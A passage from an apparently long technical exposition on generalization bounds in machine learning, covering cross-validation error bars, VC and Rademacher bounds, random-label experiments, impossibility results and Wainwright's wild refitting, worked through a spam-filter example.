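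A team may dislike a filter that picks its model at random. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, averaging the models' predictions gives a risk no higher than the mixture's, so the mixture's bound still applies. With 0-1 loss, the team can use a majority vote. A vote of five models is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong, so its risk is at most 5/3 of their average risk. This raises the 6.25% bound to 10.4%, although the vote may well be better than the individual models. In *Aggregated Hold-Out*, Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle (2021) studied averaging and voting when settings are also chosen separately in each split. In their simulations, both did much better than a single split, and sometimes better than cross-validation followed by retraining.

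### What stability adds

A learner is stable if changing one training example barely changes its predictions. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) use a weak form of this condition. They replace one training example and measure the change in the loss on a new example, minus the change in the model's risk. If the mean square of this difference shrinks faster than 1/n, and the variance of the losses does not shrink to zero, the cross-validation error behaves like an average of n independent terms.

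If the learning algorithm is stable, the usual error bar is correct in large samples for the average risk of the k models. For 500 mistakes in 10,000, the one-sided 95% bound is 5.4%. Stability therefore reduces the margin above the observed 5% error rate to 0.36 percentage points, from 1.25 with the exact bounds.

This is compatible with the poor coverage that Bates and colleagues found. They targeted the error of the model fitted to all the data, and most of their datasets were small or had more features than examples. Bayle and colleagues used particle-physics and flight-delay data with 700 to 11,000 examples, and learners chosen to be stable. Their 95% intervals covered their target close to 95% of the time and were narrower than the alternatives.

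When Bayle and colleagues made a neural network and a random forest less stable, confidence intervals for a single algorithm's error still worked. But when they tested which of two algorithms was better, every method except a single held-out set produced too many false positives. The same instability matters more in comparisons because paired differences in loss usually vary less than single losses. Excess risk is also a difference between two risks, so estimates of it may have the same problem.

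Bounds that hold at every sample size also exist for stable learners, but they can be very loose. For ridge regression, a form of regularized least squares, Bayle and colleagues found that the narrowest interval from these bounds was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own intervals.

Error bars for algorithm risk need another term, because each example affects the estimate both when it serves as a test and through the models it helps to train. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derived an exact formula that separates these two roles. If joint effects of several examples are small, the variance is approximately

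(V + T + 2C)/n

where V measures the variation from testing, T the variation from training and C the covariance between them. None of these depends on the number of folds to first order. T and C vanish in large samples if the learner minimizes the same smooth loss that the team reports. The usual error bar is therefore right for logistic regression scored by log loss, but it can be wrong for a spam filter that minimizes log loss and reports its share of mistakes.

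### Limits on testing an algorithm

Luo and Barber proved that no black-box test can bound algorithm risk without such assumptions unless the number of data points is many times the training-set size of interest. A black-box test may run the algorithm any number of times on real or simulated data but cannot inspect its code. Its task is to certify that the algorithm risk at training size n is below a threshold τ. For every algorithm and distribution whose risk is not below τ, the test may wrongly certify that it is with probability at most α.

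Suppose the loss is bounded, the true algorithm risk is R, the worst possible model has risk R_max, and N examples are available. Apart from a tiny correction to τ, the chance that the test certifies an algorithm that deserves it is at most

α · (1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n)

An example shows where this comes from. Suppose the team's algorithm is perfect, and the team wants to certify a risk below 10% for training sets of 8,000. A second algorithm behaves identically unless its training set contains a very rare kind of email, in which case it returns a classifier that is always wrong. If 10% of training sets of 8,000 contain such an email, the second algorithm has a risk of 10%, so the team must certify it at most 5% of the time.

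The team's 10,000 emails have an 88% chance of containing none of the rare kind, in which case the team cannot tell the two algorithms apart. Simulated data do not help, because there are infinitely many possible kinds to try. So the test can certify the perfect algorithm at most 5%/0.88, or 5.7%, of the time, hardly more often than it certifies a bad one.

A simple test comes close to this limit. It divides the data into separate batches of n + 1 examples, trains the algorithm on n examples from each batch, tests it on the remaining one, and counts the mistakes across batches. Certifying a risk below 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 batches without a mistake. For n = 8,000, this requires about 232,000 emails. With only 10,000 emails, the team could certify the algorithm for training sets of about 340.

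Assuming the algorithm is stable mostly does not help. The limit stays the same even if the test only has to be valid for algorithms where removing one of 8,000 training emails has at most a 1 in 4,000 chance of changing whether a new prediction is correct. If that chance is far smaller, say 1 in 1.6 million, model risk differs from algorithm risk by at most 1 point on average, so the team can test one fitted model and use the result for both. But a team can't simply check that its algorithm is stable. Luo and Barber cite a similar impossibility result for black-box tests of stability.

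These limits concern the worst case over all algorithms. Someone who can analyse the algorithm mathematically may do better, and Luo and Barber note that the risk of nearest-neighbour methods is relatively easy to estimate. The limits also do not apply to a fitted model. The team can bound its risk with the 2,000 held-out emails, however the algorithm behaves on other training sets.

### Retraining and the disagreement rate

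After testing h, the team may retrain on all 10,000 emails and deploy the new classifier f. More data usually helps, so f is probably better than h. But f has not been tested on emails outside its training data, and the 5.9% bound does not apply to it.

Bax and Le (2015), in *Some Theory For Practical Classifier Validation*, describe a repair called withhold and gap. If f is wrong about an email, then either h is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree. Writing D for the probability that they disagree on a new email,

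R(f) ≤ R(h) + D

The team can estimate D without labels. Suppose it runs both classifiers on 20,000 fresh, unlabelled emails and they disagree on 200. The exact upper bound on D at 97.5% confidence is then 1.15%. The held-out bound on R(h) at 97.5% confidence is 6.05%, so R(f) is at most 6.05% + 1.15% = 7.2% with 95% confidence. If the team only cares about a particular set of emails it already has, it can count the disagreements on them and needs no margin for sampling error in D.

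The bound is higher than the one for h because it counts every disagreement as a mistake by f. The team can lower it by labeling only the 200 emails where f and h disagree. If f is wrong on 80 of them, the chance that f is wrong and h is right is at most 0.5% at 97.5% confidence, and the bound on R(f) falls to 6.55%. Either bound on R(f) can replace the held-out bound in the earlier formula for excess risk over the best model in the class, as long as the failure probabilities still add up to 5%.

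The team cannot measure D on the 2,000 held-out emails, because f trained on them. If f memorizes its training data, it gives the recorded label for each of these emails, so it disagrees with h exactly where h made a mistake. The measured disagreement is then 5%, however often the two classifiers disagree on new emails.

Bax and Le compare withhold and gap with a union bound over every classifier that the learner could return, which lets the team use all its data for both training and testing. With n = 10,000 and n¹⁰ such classifiers, the union bound's margin is 6.9 points. Hoeffding's margin for 2,000 held-out emails is 2.7 points, so withhold and gap has the smaller total margin if the disagreement rate is below 4.2%. With only n³ classifiers, the rate would have to be below 1.2%. Comparing only the margins favours withhold and gap, because the union bound adds its margin to the training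 error, which is usually lower than the held-out error. If the training error is 3% and the held-out error is 5%, the disagreement rate for n¹⁰ classifiers must be below 2.2% rather than 4.2%.

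## Bounds that hold for every model in an infinite class

A team that trains on all 10,000 emails has no independent test set, so it has to compute its bound from the same emails. The team does not know in advance which model training will return, so the bound has to hold simultaneously for every model it could return. For a list of N models chosen before seeing the data, the union bound gives a margin of √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) on n examples that holds for all N models simultaneously.

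Most classes in use are infinite. Suppose the spam filter multiplies 20 numerical features of an email by 20 weights, adds up the results and flags the email if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights and the threshold can take any value, so N and the margin are both infinite. A computer stores each of these 21 numbers in a fixed number of bits, which makes N finite, but then the margin depends on the storage format. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 15.3 points with 32 bits per number and 21.6 points with 64 bits, although the extra bits only add models that label almost all emails the same way as models already in the class.

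### Covering the class with a finite net

One repair is to apply the union bound only to a net, a finite set of models chosen so that every model in the class is close to one of them. Suppose the 21 numbers all lie between −1 and 1, and the loss on any email changes by at most r when none of the numbers changes by more than r. A grid with spacing 2r has about 1/r values per number, or (1/r)²¹ models in total. Every model in the class is within r of a grid model, so its risk and its training error each differ from the grid model's by at most r. The margin for the whole class is therefore

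2r + √( (21·ln(1/r) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

A finer grid shrinks the first term but enlarges the second only slowly, because the second depends on the logarithm of the number of models. With r = 0.003, the margin is 8.5 points and no longer depends on how the computer stores the weights.

This argument needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights. The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 when a tiny change in a weight moves an email across the threshold, so two models with almost equal weights can have quite different training errors.

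### A second, imaginary sample

The other repair counts what the models do to the data instead of counting the models. On 10,000 emails, even an infinite class can produce only finitely many different sets of labels. The union bound cannot use this count directly, because a model's risk also depends on emails outside the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded this theory, got around the problem by replacing the risk with the error rate on a second sample of n emails that nobody has to collect. The proof, known as symmetrization, has four steps:

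1. Suppose some model's training error differs from its risk by at least ε. On a second sample, that model's error rate is probably close to its risk. If nε² is at least 2, the two samples' error rates then differ by at least ε/2 with a probability of at least one half. So the chance that some model strays by ε is at most twice the chance that some model's two error rates differ by ε/2.
2. Only the labels on these 2n emails now matter. Let S(2n) be the largest number of different labellings that the class can give to 2n inputs. The function S is the growth function of the class.
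3. Toss a coin for each i to decide whether the i-th emails of the two samples trade places. This leaves all probabilities unchanged, since the emails are i.i.d. For one fixed labelling, the difference between the two error rates becomes an average of n terms with random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it reaches ε/2 in either direction to 2exp(−nε²/8).
4. The union bound over the labellings gives a total of at most 4·S(2n)·exp(−nε²/8).

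The result is useful only if S grows more slowly than exponentially. For a rule with a single score and a movable threshold, n inputs with different scores allow n + 1 labellings, because the threshold must fall into one of n + 1 gaps. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in all 2^d ways. It is 1 for the threshold rule, which can label any one input either way but cannot flag the lower of two scores without flagging the higher. A weighted sum of k features with a threshold has d = k + 1. Once n exceeds d, the number of labellings is at most the number of ways to pick d or fewer of the n inputs, which is no more than (en/d)^d. The logarithm of this bound grows like d·ln(n/d).

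Vapnik's version of the theorem has better constants than these four steps give. As Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, state it, if n is greater than both 4 and d, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

|Rₙ(h) − R(h)| < 2·√( (d·(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(9/δ)) / n )

The table gives this margin for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

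| Class | VC dimension | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one score | 1 | 8.0 points |
| Weighted sum of 20 features | 21 | 26.1 points |
| Weighted sum of 1,000 features | 1,001 | 127 points (vacuous) |

The margin passes 100 points at a VC dimension of about 540. With 20 features, the team would need about 13 million emails to reduce it to 1 point, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided margin of 1 point for a single model with about 18,000 held-out emails. The 26.1-point margin is even wider than the 21.6 points that the crude union bound gave for 64-bit weights. The theorem is a poor source of numbers, but it is valuable because it identifies a property of the class that makes learning possible on every distribution.

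### Excess risk of the empirical risk minimizer

The argument used to bound excess risk for a finite list also works for an infinite class. Let Δ be the largest difference between training error and risk over all models in the class, h the model with the lowest training error, and g the one with the lowest risk. The excess risk of h over g is at most 2Δ, one Δ for each model, plus any optimization error. Koltchinskii (2006), in *2004 IMS Medallion Lecture*, credits the inequality to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who derived several bounds on excess risk from it.

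For the filter with 20 features, 2Δ is 52 points. The team can nearly halve this because g does not depend on the sample, so the one-model margin used earlier for the best achievable risk is enough for g. With δ split equally, the excess risk is at most 26.1 + 1.4, or 27.5 points. The team obtained a bound of 3.4 points when it held out 2,000 emails and also knew the lowest training error on the other 8,000.

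### Complexity measured with coin tosses

The VC dimension describes the worst possible set of inputs. The emails that the team has may be much easier, for instance because many features nearly duplicate one another. Koltchinskii and, independently, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi proposed measuring the class on the sample itself. Toss a fair coin for each example and let σᵢ be +1 or −1 accordingly. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the class is

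the average over coin tosses of max over f of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·(loss of f on example i)

The Rademacher complexity of a class on a sample is large if, for most sequences of coin tosses, the class contains a model whose losses correlate with the tosses. *Local Rademacher complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) proves that the largest amount by which any model's risk exceeds its training error is, in expectation, at most twice the expected complexity. The proof first replaces the risk with the average loss on a second sample, which can only raise the expected largest deviation. Randomly swapping examples between the two samples then turns their difference into a sum with random signs. This sum splits into two, one per sample, which gives the factor of two.

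For classifiers with 0-1 loss, training on random labels gives the complexity directly. With labels and predictions coded as +1 or −1, the loss is (1 − y·f(x))/2. The coin-weighted average of the losses is then half the average coin, which is zero in expectation, plus half the average of −σᵢyᵢ·f(xᵢ). Since yᵢ is fixed, −σᵢyᵢ is also a fair coin. The complexity therefore equals one half minus the lowest error rate that any model in the class achieves when the labels are coin tosses, averaged over the tosses.

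An exact average would require 2ⁿ minimizations, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out. One is enough in practice, because changing a single email or coin moves the lowest error rate by at most 1/n, so the result varies little from one set of tosses to the next. If μ is the lowest error rate on one set of coin-toss labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

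R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + (1 − 2μ) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the last term is 4.1 points. For the threshold rule, μ averages 49.2%, so the full margin is about 5.7 points, compared with 8.0 from the VC theorem. If the best filter with 20 features gets 47% of the coin-toss labels wrong, its margin is 10.1 points instead of 26.1.

The complexity also need not grow with the number of features if the weights are small enough. Suppose each prediction is a weighted sum of an email's features, the squared weights add up to at most 1, and each email's squared features also add up to at most 1. The largest coin-weighted average prediction is then the length of the vector (1/n)·Σσᵢxᵢ, which is at most 1/√n on average. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the prediction does, the complexity of the losses is also at most 1/√n. With 10,000 emails, the margin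 is at most 6.1 points whether there are 20 features or 20 million.

The random-label bound requires the true minimum μ. If the training procedure gets 48% of the coin tosses wrong but another model in the class gets only 46% wrong, the team's margin is 4 points too small. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) notes that nobody can guarantee finding the best fit for modern neural networks, so training on random labels only estimates their complexity. Missing the best fit makes the margin too small, so the resulting bound can understate the risk.

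The bound has another weakness even when the minimum is known. On coin-toss labels, every model's risk is 50%, so the best-fitting model has a generalization gap of 50% − μ. The margin contains twice this gap, which amounts to assuming that a model trained on real labels overfits about as badly as one trained on noise. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), a physics thesis, uses this interpretation to explain why such bounds are loose on real data, where the inputs carry information about the labels.

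### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the random-label test on image classifiers. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes chosen at random and left the networks and training settings unchanged. The table shows results without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights. The last two networks are multilayer perceptrons, which do not use the two-dimensional layout of an image.

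| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% |

Inception's generalization gap was 14 points with the true labels and 90 points with random ones. The hypothesis class, the images and the training error were the same both times. A margin computed only from the class, the images and the sample size is therefore the same in both cases, and it must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels. In a two-class problem, a network that can fit every set of coin-toss labels has μ = 0, and the margin is over 100 points whatever the real labels are.

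The result also held for the larger images of ImageNet, where a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on over a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes. Common ways of restraining a network did not reliably prevent this. With them switched on, the ImageNet network still reached about 90%, although AlexNet with a penalty on large weights failed to fit the random CIFAR-10 labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can produce any labelling of n inputs with k features. For 10,000 emails with 20 features, this takes 20,020 weights, which is very small by current standards.

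Some training procedures resist fitting random labels. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) tested self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces given labels with the model's own predictions, and found that its fit to random labels got worse as the training set grew. This is encouraging but does not give a bound, because the relevant class contains every model that the procedure could return on any data. The model in that class that best fits a given set of random labels may be one that the procedure returns for a different set of labels.

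### Only models near the best one matter

For small classes, these margins are too large for a different reason. They cover every model in the class, including models so bad that an empirical risk minimizer would almost never return them. The resulting bounds shrink no faster than 1/√n, while actual excess risk often shrinks like 1/n, as it did in the example of estimating a normal mean with a sample average.

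The simplest improvement applies when h makes no training mistakes. Suppose h has a risk above ε but is right on all n training emails. On a second sample it would probably make at least nε/2 mistakes. Under random swaps, the chance that all of these land in the second sample is at most 2^(−nε/2), which is far smaller than Hoeffding's bound for small ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model without a training mistake therefore satisfies

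R(h) ≤ (2/n)·( log₂ S(2n) + log₂(2/δ) )

For 20 features and 10,000 emails, this is 4.9%, compared with 26.1% from the general theorem, and it shrinks almost like 1/n.

Localization extends this gain to problems in which even the best model makes mistakes. The argument works with differences in loss between a model and the best model, g. Two models with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same losses, so the difference fluctuates little, just as paired comparisons were more precise than separate ones. Koltchinskii describes the argument as a loop:

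1. Start with a radius r = 1, which admits every model in the class, since no excess risk can exceed 1.
2. Bound the largest deviation of the loss differences among models whose excess risk is at most r. Call the bound U(r).
3. Since h has a training error no higher than g's, its excess risk is at most U(r). So h lies in the smaller set of models with excess risk up to U(r).
4. Set r to U(r) and repeat.

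Each round slightly increases the probability of failure. The radius shrinks until it reaches a fixed point, where U(r) = r, and this radius bounds the excess risk.

Koltchinskii shows that for models that are weighted sums of d fixed features, the main term of U(r) is at most √(r·d/n), if the mean squared difference in loss is at most r for every model with excess risk up to r. The fixed point is then d/n. With d = 20, n = 10,000 and all constants set to 1, the radius falls from 1 to 0.045, 0.0095, 0.0043 and 0.0029, approaching 0.002. The first round gives the usual 1/√n result, and the later rounds lower the radius toward d/n. The limit matches the average excess risk found earlier for least squares with 20 features and a noise variance of 1.

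Richer classes gain less. If the logarithm of the number of models needed for a net of radius r grows like r^(−2ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1, the rate is n^(−1/(1+ρ)), which ranges from nearly 1/n down to nearly 1/√n. For kernel machines with bounded weights, Bartlett and colleagues compute the radius from the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the matrix of similarities between training examples, divided by n. Up to a constant, it is at most the smallest value, over all h from 0 to n, of

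h/n + √( (λ_{h+1} + … + λₙ) / n )

If the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then with 10,000 examples, h = 0 gives 0.01 and h = 10 gives 0.0013. With h = 10, the first ten directions in the data contribute 0.001, at the fast rate, and the remaining directions add only about 0.0003.

### What the team would have to know

The fast rate requires that, for some constant B, the variance of the loss difference between each model and g is at most B times the model's excess risk. The team usually cannot check this condition. For squared loss, it holds if the losses are bounded and the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its models. For 0-1 loss, it depends on the label noise. Suppose g is the Bayes classifier and a fraction q of labels is flipped at random. A model that disagrees with g on a share p of emails has an excess risk of (1 − 2q)·p, and the variance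 of the loss difference is at most p, so B = 1/(1 − 2q) is enough. B is then 1.25 for 10% noise and 50 for 49% noise. With one label per email, the team has no general way to bound q away from one half.

Koltchinskii's first bound also loses its fast rate if several different models tie for best. The set of near-best models then stays wide no matter how small r gets. To recover the rate, he needs finer measures of the geometry of the class.

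Many of these theorems, including Koltchinskii's for estimating the radius from data and the kernel result above, also contain universal constants that their proofs do not specify. Bartlett and colleagues do give every constant in one theorem, whose bound on excess risk can be computed from the data once B is known. The main term is 705/B times the estimated radius. For squared loss with values up to 1, B is 1, and the radius includes a fixed term of 124·ln(4/δ)/n. At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 38, on a loss that cannot exceed 1. Even for a very simple class, the bound would need at least about 380,000 examples to fall below 1. Bartlett and colleagues say that the constants are probably far from optimal and that the 705 would be 7 without a technical obstacle. With 7, the bound would still be at least 0.40 for 10,000 examples. Localized bounds explain how fast excess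 risk shrinks, but the team cannot learn from them how large it is at this sample size.

### Bounds that grow with more data

After the random-label experiments, many researchers tried to shrink the class to the networks that training produces, typically by using bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, computed two such bounds for five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the training set size n grew, the test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least like n^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values with larger training sets. These networks were trained on one example per step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

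They then built a case in which no choice of class helps. Each input has a short part that determines the label and a very long part that is pure noise. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step, which adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The informative part contributes 4 to the score of the correct class on every example. On a training example, the noise part contributes about 32 more, because the weights contain that same noise. On a new example, the noise contributions nearly cancel. With 10,000 training examples and about 10 million noise features, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1, so the risk is about 0.003%.

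If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the noise contributes −32, the total score is −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may fail on a set of datasets with total probability δ, but the set must be the same for all models. If δ is at most 1/4, some dataset and its reversal are both outside this failure set. The classifier trained on the first has almost no risk but gets every example in the second wrong, so the margin must be almost 100 percentage points. This holds even for the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that training returns on datasets outside the failure set, and even if all of them have almost no risk.

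Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a trained network. The inputs came from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and each input was labeled by the sphere it came from. The test error of a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units fell like 1/√n. But when they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them.

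The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limits its relevance to a team that only wants an upper bound on risk. The deviation that breaks these bounds is an error rate far above the risk, which is harmless for an upper bound. The argument therefore may not apply to a purely one-sided uniform bound. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this but note that existing techniques bound both sides, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated as one-sided, fail in their example. They also do not rule out good bounds for networks trained with explicit penalties on the weights, or for modified networks. For example, deleting the noise weights from their linear classifier produces one with few weights and a good bound, but it is a different classifier.

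### An estimate that sees only the model and its training data

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader impossibility result, which limits how tight a bound can be and so covers one-sided bounds too. It applies to any formula that estimates the returned model's risk from that model and the training set. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such formula is off by at least about 1/8 in many cases.

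An example with emails shows why. Suppose there are 20,000 possible emails, all equally likely, and the class can label them in every possible way. The true labelling is picked at random from these, and the team sees 10,000 emails drawn from the 20,000. In one scenario, the learning algorithm ignores the data and always returns a particular model, which happens to be the true labelling and so has zero risk. In the other, the algorithm picks at random among all models that fit the training data. This model is wrong on about half of the emails outside the training set, which make up at least half of all possible emails, so its risk is at least about 25%. The training set and the returned model look the same in both scenarios, so any formula must give the same estimate for both and be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

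The result assumes nothing about how labels relate to inputs. Critics can object that real images and emails do not have labels picked at random from all possible labellings, and that a formula may be accurate on the distributions that occur in practice. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorem covers, and that tightness in every case may not be an important goal. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight.

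Giving the formula a full description of the learning algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some suitable part of a rich class well, its risk is hard to estimate on other parts. In one example, the inputs are strings of bits and the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. For algorithms that favour a certain family of parity rules, no formula can reliably estimate the risk to within 25 percentage points on all parity rules.

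These results don't apply to held-out evaluation, because a team that holds out 2,000 emails, for example, knows that the algorithm did not use them to choose the model. In the first scenario above, someone who knew that the algorithm ignored the data could likewise have estimated its risk accurately from the training error.

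## Refitting the model to artificially perturbed labels

A team can usually rerun the routine that trained its model. Wild refitting, which Wainwright introduced in 2025, reruns the routine on labels altered in a known way and uses the change in the fit to bound the model's excess risk. It needs only one dataset and no knowledge of how the routine works. The original version covers numerical predictions fitted by least squares, such as the probability that an email is spam.

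### Optimism

Write each label as yᵢ = f\*(xᵢ) + wᵢ. Here f\* is the best possible predictor under squared loss, which is the average label for each input, and the noise wᵢ averages zero. The analysis uses a fixed design, so the inputs stay the same and only the labels are random. The excess risk of a fitted model h over f\* is then its average squared distance from f\* at the training inputs:

E = (1/n)·Σ (h(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ))²

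Since yᵢ − h(xᵢ) equals wᵢ − (h(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ)), squaring both sides gives

(yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² = wᵢ² − 2wᵢ·(h(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ)) + (h(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ))²

Averaging over the examples and rearranging gives

E = [training error of h − training error of f\*] + 2·optimism

where optimism = (1/n)·Σ wᵢ·(h(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ)).

The term in brackets is called the empirical excess risk. The optimism is large when the model has fit the noise. When the model is the average of n draws with variance σ², the optimism averages σ²/n, which is half the generalization gap of 2σ²/n found earlier.

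The team cannot compute the bracket, because the training error of f\* is the average squared noise. But if f\* belongs to the hypothesis class and h has the lowest training error in it, the bracket is at most zero. The team can then drop the bracket and bound E by twice the optimism. If the class is also convex, E is at most the optimism.

If f\* lies outside the class, dropping the bracket can leave out almost all of the excess risk. In the earlier example with a billion kinds of email, a model that predicts 0.5 for every email has no excess risk if each label is an independent coin toss, but it has an excess risk of 0.25, all of it in the bracket, if the kind of email determines the label. Wild refitting cannot distinguish these two cases, so a user has to assume that the class contains f\* or know the noise level.

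### The procedure

After training h, the team does the following:

1. It computes the residuals eᵢ = yᵢ − h(xᵢ).
2. It tosses a fair coin for each example to get a sign εᵢ of +1 or −1, and multiplies the residual by it.
3. It picks a noise scale ρ > 0 and creates new labels h(xᵢ) + ρ·εᵢ·eᵢ.
4. It retrains on the new labels to get a second model, h_ρ.
5. It computes the wild optimism, (1/n)·Σ εᵢeᵢ·(h_ρ(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)).

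In the new problem, h is the true function and the team knows the noise, so it can compute the optimism directly. Flipping signs keeps the size of each residual, so the method allows for noise that is stronger for some inputs than for others. If the team has a better model than h, it can use that model, called the pilot, to compute the residuals in step 1.

The simplest case is fitting a mean to four measurements, which here average 6. The table shows one set of coin tosses with ρ = 1.

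| Measurement | Residual | Sign | Flipped residual | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | − | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | −1 | + | −1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | + | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | + | 4 | 10 |

The new labels average 7.5, so the fit moves by 1.5. The flipped residuals also average 1.5, so the wild optimism is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. For other values of ρ, the fit moves by 1.5ρ and the wild optimism is 2.25ρ.

Suppose the true mean is 5. The excess risk is then (6 − 5)² = 1. The noise values are −2, 0, 1 and 5, which average 1, so the true optimism is also 1. The training error is 6.5 and the average squared noise is 7.5. The identity gives 6.5 − 7.5 + 2 × 1 = 1, which matches the excess risk.

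### Two theorems

Let h₀ be the model that the routine would return if the labels had no noise, and let ‖f − g‖ be the root of the average squared difference between two models at the training inputs. Wainwright's first theorem takes any r that is at least ‖h − h₀‖, and the noise scale ρ at which the refit moves exactly twice as far, so that ‖h_ρ − h‖ = 2r. For any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − 4·exp(−t²),

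optimism ≤ wild optimism + (3r + ‖h₀ − f\*‖)·2t·max|wᵢ|/√n + A

The middle term allows for luck in the coin tosses and the noise. The last term, A, is called the pilot error and arises because residuals are not the true noise. The proof has five steps:

1. If the noise is symmetric around zero, its signs are fair coin tosses once we know its sizes. Apart from a small correction when h₀ differs from f\*, the true optimism is at most the largest average product of the noise and f − h₀ over all models f within r of h₀.
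2. This maximum changes little if we replace the signs with fresh coin tosses, because both versions are probably close to the same average.
3. The team doesn't know h₀, but every model within r of h₀ is within 2r of h. The search can therefore use h as its centre if it doubles the radius.
4. Replacing the noise with the residuals changes the maximum by at most A.
5. The refit finds this maximum. Minimizing squared error on the new labels is the same as minimizing ‖f − h‖²/2 minus ρ times the average product of εᵢeᵢ and f − h. So among all models at the same distance from h, the refit has the largest product.

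The maximum in these steps is related to Rademacher complexity but is taken only over models near h. The team obtains it from a training run, so they do not need to analyse the model class.

The first theorem needs a value for r. Let W(d) be the largest average product of εᵢeᵢ and f − h over models f within distance d of h. By step 5, W at distance ‖h_ρ − h‖ equals the wild optimism. The second theorem states that for any t ≥ 3, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−t²), the unknown distance s = ‖h − h₀‖ satisfies

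s² ≤ max{ W((2 + 1/t)·s), t⁴/n } + (6·max|wᵢ|/t)·s² + A

### Choosing the noise scale

Wainwright turns the second theorem into a practical rule for convex classes by leaving out the remainder terms. For any ρ, the distance s is then at most the larger of two numbers that the team can compute:

B₁(ρ) = ‖h_ρ − h‖ and B₂(ρ) = 2·(wild optimism)/‖h_ρ − h‖

As ρ grows, B₁ never falls, because the refit moves further, and B₂ never rises. The bound is lowest where the two curves cross. The procedure sets r to the bound's value there, then increases ρ until the refit has moved by 2r, and uses the wild optimism at that scale.

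For the four measurements, B₁ is 1.5ρ and B₂ is always 3, so the curves cross at ρ = 2 and r = 3. The true distance is 1. The refit moves by 2r = 6 at ρ = 4, where the wild optimism is 9, compared with a true optimism of 1. Across the possible coin tosses, r is equally likely to be 0, 1, 3 or 4, so a quarter of coin patterns give a bound of zero for an estimate that is off by 1.

Wainwright says the method needs a single call to the training routine, but that is true only for a given ρ. Each point on the two curves takes another refit, and so does each attempt to reach 2r. Trying ten values takes about as much computation as ten-fold cross-validation, though the result applies to the fitted model rather than to an average over training sets. Ordinary least squares is an exception because doubling ρ doubles how far the refit moves, so one refit gives both curves, which always cross at ρ =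 2.

### How tight the bound is

For least squares with 10,000 examples, 20 features and normal noise with variance 1, the excess risk averages 0.002. The square of the crossing value r averages about 0.008, four times as much. It falls below the true excess risk in only about 0.2% of datasets, even though it omits the remainder terms. With a single feature that is always 1, which amounts to fitting a mean, it falls below the true excess risk about 30% of the time, because the wild optimism then depends on a single random draw and no averaging reduces its variation.

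The remainder terms are meant to cover such bad luck, but they are large. The largest of 10,000 noise values is typically about 4. Even if the team knew r exactly, the middle term of the first theorem would be 0.022 at 95% confidence, which is 11 times the excess risk. This term is smaller relative to the excess risk in harder problems with more data. For example, it is about 0.035 for an image of 512 by 512 pixels with an excess risk of 0.09.

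The second theorem is much looser. Its bound on s² is useful only if t is more than six times the largest noise value. If that value is 4, t must exceed 24, and t⁴/n alone is then more than 33. The inequality depends on the units of the labels, so changing them helps, but even the best units give a bound of about 3.5 on a quantity whose true value is about 0.002. The theorems explain why the method should work with enough data. A team that leaves out the remainders gets an estimate, usually a cautious one in rich classes, and not a 95% certificate.

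### What the user has to assume

Three quantities in the theorems depend on the unknown f\*: the largest noise value, the distance from h₀ to f\*, and the pilot error. With h as the pilot, the pilot error is

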